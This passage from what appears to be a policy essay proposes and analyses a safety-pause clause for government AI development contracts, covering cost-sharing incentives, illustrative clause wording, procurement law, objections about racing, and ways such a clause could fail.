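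The contract can set a first pause period of six weeks and let the parties renew it for four weeks at a time, but only on new evidence, such as another test or a failed repair. Six weeks would have covered OpenAI's two-week training pause and the 19 days in June when Anthropic's models were at least partly unavailable. The ten-week pause in the example would need one renewal.

Unlike the ordinary stop-work clause, a safety clause should not force the developer to restart a dangerous training run because an official missed a deadline. When the protected period ends, the contract could stop extending the delivery date. The developer could then stay paused at its own risk, or either side could ask to end the work.

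The restart conditions should specify the test the model has to pass, the safeguards the developer has to install, and the person who certifies both. The parties may not know these on the first day, so the clause could give them ten days to agree. Restarting in stages, beginning with a small run, would catch some failures before the full run. The government restored access to Anthropic's models in stages in June, after the company had trained a filter to block the method people could use to bypass its safeguards.

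### Who pays and how the date moves

It is fairer to move the delivery date by the delay the pause actually caused than by one day for each day of the pause. The day-for-day method is simple, but as with a stop-work order, the actual delay may be shorter or longer than the pause. The delay should be measured against the last schedule before the trigger, so the developer should submit an up-to-date schedule every month.

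The developer could pay the full cost of a pause, the government could pay it, the two could split it, or whoever caused the danger could pay. Charging whoever caused the danger sounds fairest, but a pause may end long before anyone can prove the cause. A fixed split is quicker, with exceptions for when the developer was careless or something the government supplied was faulty.

The choice affects a developer's incentives. Suppose the developer considers only its own money, and continuing might cause an accident that would cost it $100 million. If pausing would remove that risk, the developer pauses when the chance of the accident multiplied by $100 million is more than the pause would cost it.

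| Terms | Cost of a ten-week pause to the developer | Chance of harm above which it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Default is certain | $25.0 million ($22 million owed, plus $3 million in standing costs) | 25% |
| The delay is excused but unpaid | $3.0 million | 3% |
| The delay is excused, and the government pays half the standing costs for six weeks | $2.1 million | 2.1% |
| The delay is excused, and the government pays all the standing costs | $0 | 0% |

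Under the first set of terms, the developer would keep working despite a one-in-five chance of a $100 million accident. Excusing the delay lowers the risk threshold for pausing by 22 percentage points, and the government's $900,000 lowers it by less than one more point. An agency with no money for pauses can therefore get most of the benefit by excusing the delay. If the government paid in full, the developer would pause for any danger, however small, and might invent one to hide ordinary lateness.

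The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- **Default is rarely certain.** If the developer thinks there is an even chance of default, its expected cost is $14 million and it pauses above 14 percent.
- **Default also costs the developer the rest of the contract.** If it would have collected another $30 million and spent $22 million to finish, the threshold with certain default is 33 percent, not 25.
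- **A pause may not remove the danger.** If it only halves the chance of an accident, every threshold doubles.
- **Other people may suffer most of the harm.** *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes this in its analysis of why AI companies race. If the accident would cost others another $900 million, a $3 million pause is worthwhile above 0.3 percent, a tenth of the developer's own threshold.

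The last figure supports some public payment, though it does not include the delay's cost to the agency. Nobody can measure a 2 or 3 percent chance of an AI accident with much confidence. The table is more useful for comparing clauses than for predicting when a company will stop.

### If the work never becomes safe

If a model fails every restart test, the parties could agree on a smaller product, such as the last version that passed, at a lower price. Otherwise they need a way to end the work without blaming either side.

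One option is to end the contract with the government paying the developer's costs but no profit. If the example contract ended this way on 10 May 2027, the developer would recover $14 million for its work, $0.9 million for the pause and $0.6 million in settlement costs. It has already received $10 million, so it would get another $5.5 million. That is less than the $9 million it would get from a termination for convenience, but far better than owing $22 million after a default. Because this ending is cheap for the agency, the clause should not allow it after a pause that the agency ordered for its own reasons.

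The contract also has to cover the unfinished model, which the developer might want to delete and the agency might want to keep. The safest default is to store the model securely and not transfer it until the new recipient has passed its own safety review.

### Illustrative wording

The following wording is the author's illustration for a fixed-price contract. No agency has approved it, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

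> **(a) Pause.** The Contractor's Safety Officer may pause work listed in Attachment 1 if (1) a test result meets a threshold in Attachment 2, or a named expert finds in writing that the result leaves open whether the threshold is met; (2) a critical safety incident occurs; (3) an agency listed in Attachment 2 requests a pause in writing; or (4) the Safety Officer believes in good faith that continuing could cause serious harm.
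>
> **(b) Confirmation.** The Contractor shall notify the Contracting Officer within 24 hours and let the Evaluator repeat any relevant test. The Evaluator shall report within 7 days. The Contracting Officer shall confirm or reject the pause, with reasons, within 14 days of the notice.
>
> **(c) Time.** A confirmed pause extends the delivery date by the delay it causes, including any necessary rollback and restart. If the Evaluator does not support a good-faith pause, the extension is no more than 7 days. If the Contracting Officer does not decide in time, the pause counts as confirmed for this paragraph only.
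>
> **(d) Length.** A confirmed pause may last up to 6 weeks. The Contracting Officer may renew it up to three times, for 4 weeks each, on new evidence.
>
> **(e) Payment.** For the first 6 weeks of a confirmed pause, the Government shall pay half the Contractor's reasonable and unavoidable standing costs, up to $900,000.
>
> **(f) Restart.** The parties shall agree on restart conditions within 10 days of the notice. The Contractor shall resume when the Evaluator certifies that the work meets them.
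>
> **(g) Ending.** Either party may end the paused work without fault if the last renewal expires, if the Evaluator finds that the work cannot meet the restart conditions, or if the Contracting Officer rejects a pause that the Evaluator supports. The Government shall then pay allowable costs without profit, subject to paragraph (e).
>
> **(h) Other clauses.** A pause that this clause protects is not a default or a failure to proceed. The Government may still order a stop under 52.242-15, on the terms of that clause.

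Only the developer can call a pause under paragraph (a). If the contracting officer could too, the agency might use this clause to stop work while paying half the price, instead of the full adjustment it would owe for a stop-work order.

### Overriding the standard clauses

Paragraph (h) has to prevail over the standard default clause (52.249-8) and the duty in the standard disputes clause (52.233-1) to keep working. The parties should put the new clause in the contract's schedule, which ranks first under the usual order of precedence.

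Paragraph (c) may also help with the *Maropakis* rule. If the contract itself moves the date, a developer accused of lateness can argue that it is relying on the contract as written and does not need a separate claim for more time. No tribunal has tested that argument on a clause like this one, so the developer should submit the claim anyway.

Whether an agency may agree to a safety-pause clause depends on the type of contract. Other transaction agreements make this easiest, because the agreements officer can negotiate the clause directly. Officials may still lack the experience to do it well. Bowne recommended that the Pentagon prioritize training in these agreements, commercial contracts and AI.

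In an ordinary FAR contract, the contracting officer can add a special clause if no law or regulation forbids it. Changing the effect of a required clause is a deviation, which needs approval from the agency head or a delegate. Drafting can make a deviation less likely. For example, a schedule that sets delivery at "30 September 2027, plus any delay under paragraph (c)" changes the due date without changing the default clause. Paragraph (h) more clearly alters the required clauses, so a careful contracting officer would ask for approval. The developer should ask for a copy of the approval, because a board may not enforce a term that the officer had no authority to accept.

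In a commercial contract, the parties can tailor the paragraph on excusable delay but not the one on disputes. A term that departs from customary commercial practice needs a waiver, and a developer would struggle to show that safety pauses are customary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' safety policies on whether they promise to pause development when controls are inadequate. The best four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. These scores are for public policies, not contracts, but they provide little evidence of an established practice.

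Federal officials generally may not commit money that Congress has not provided, so an open-ended promise to pay for every pause could be unlawful. The $900,000 limit reduces that risk, and the agency should set that amount aside when it signs the contract.

### Objections

Developers that are behind schedule will be tempted to abuse the clause, and making them share the cost of a pause will not stop them. A company heading for a $22 million default would willingly spend $3 million on a pause that excused it. Paragraph (c) protects the agency better because it moves the deadline only by the delay that the pause causes. A developer that was six weeks behind on 1 March should still be six weeks behind when it restarts. It could use the pause to catch up on other tasks, so the agency should check the schedule for work that was late before the trigger. Some developers will still abuse the clause,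 but an agency that refuses every pause for this reason gives honest developers a reason to keep working despite a safety concern.

The Pentagon may object more strongly to losing control over an urgent military capability. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth called weapons buying "unacceptably slow" and wants the procurement system on a wartime footing. But this clause, unlike the policies in the Anthropic dispute, does not restrict how the military uses AI. Any version already in service keeps running, and the contracting officer can reject a pause.

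The officer cannot make the developer continue against the evaluator's advice, because the developer may then end the work. If only three or four companies can build the model, the agency loses real control, and it has to weigh that loss against the risk of receiving a dangerous system on time. Toh and Ayoub also found that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its own testing of major weapons systems, which makes a warning from the developer more valuable.

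Confirming a pause means showing sensitive findings to more people. The split notice limits that exposure, and the contract can restrict what the evaluator keeps and publishes. In California and New York, incident reports submitted to the state are already exempt from public records laws. Classified results are a harder problem, because if the evaluator cannot see them, nobody independent can confirm the pause. The parties should therefore choose an evaluator with the right clearances before work begins.

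Another concern is that rivals may not pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training unilaterally, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan told an interviewer that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Firstpost reported. Some research supports this worry. In the two-company model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing is a stable outcome when the danger is low enough, and even very fast progress in safety research does not rule it out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Many participants chose it even when the chance of a private loss could reach 90 percent.

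A contract clause can remove one reason to join that race, because a rival cannot take over the contract during a protected pause, but it cannot end the race. An agency that hires several developers for similar work could give them all the same clause, but they would still compete commercially. If a ten-week pause also cost the developer $5 million in commercial sales, its threshold with an excused, unpaid delay would rise from 3 to 8 percent. Reducing that pressure would take regulation or coordination between companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, before an international agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, has called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of one-off decisions, according to Fortune (2026).

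### How the clause can fail

The most likely failure may be that nobody uses the clause. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that stopping unsafe work depends not only on workers' willingness but also on whether the procedures, equipment and people around them support their formal authority to stop. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found that stopping was common but that written procedures rarely caused it, because they rarely changed the conditions of the work. Neither study was about AI, but they suggest that a safety officer whose bonus depends on the delivery date may never call a pause, whatever the contract allows.

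An agency can look for signs of this, such as softened or postponed tests, or a series of reported scores just below the threshold. A short log of the pauses that staff considered and rejected would make these patterns easier to see, and an empty log after a year of difficult tests would be suspicious.

Signs of overuse include pauses that cluster in the weeks before a payment milestone and renewal requests that repeat the previous one without a new test result. Computing records can be stronger evidence. If the developer stops training the government's model but continues training a similar commercial model on the same chips, either the danger is not what the developer claims or the developer is ignoring it in the commercial model.

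A pause can also fail technically. Perez examined 35 incidents involving autonomous systems in which a stop was possible in principle but unavailable. In 30 of them, the missing element was the technology to stop the system, not the authority. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so this is limited evidence about AI models, but it is still a good reason to rehearse a pause in the first month of the contract. The developer should stop a harmless training run, confirm that every connected agent has stopped too, save the model and restart it. If that takes three days instead of an hour, both sides will have found the problem while it is still easy to fix.
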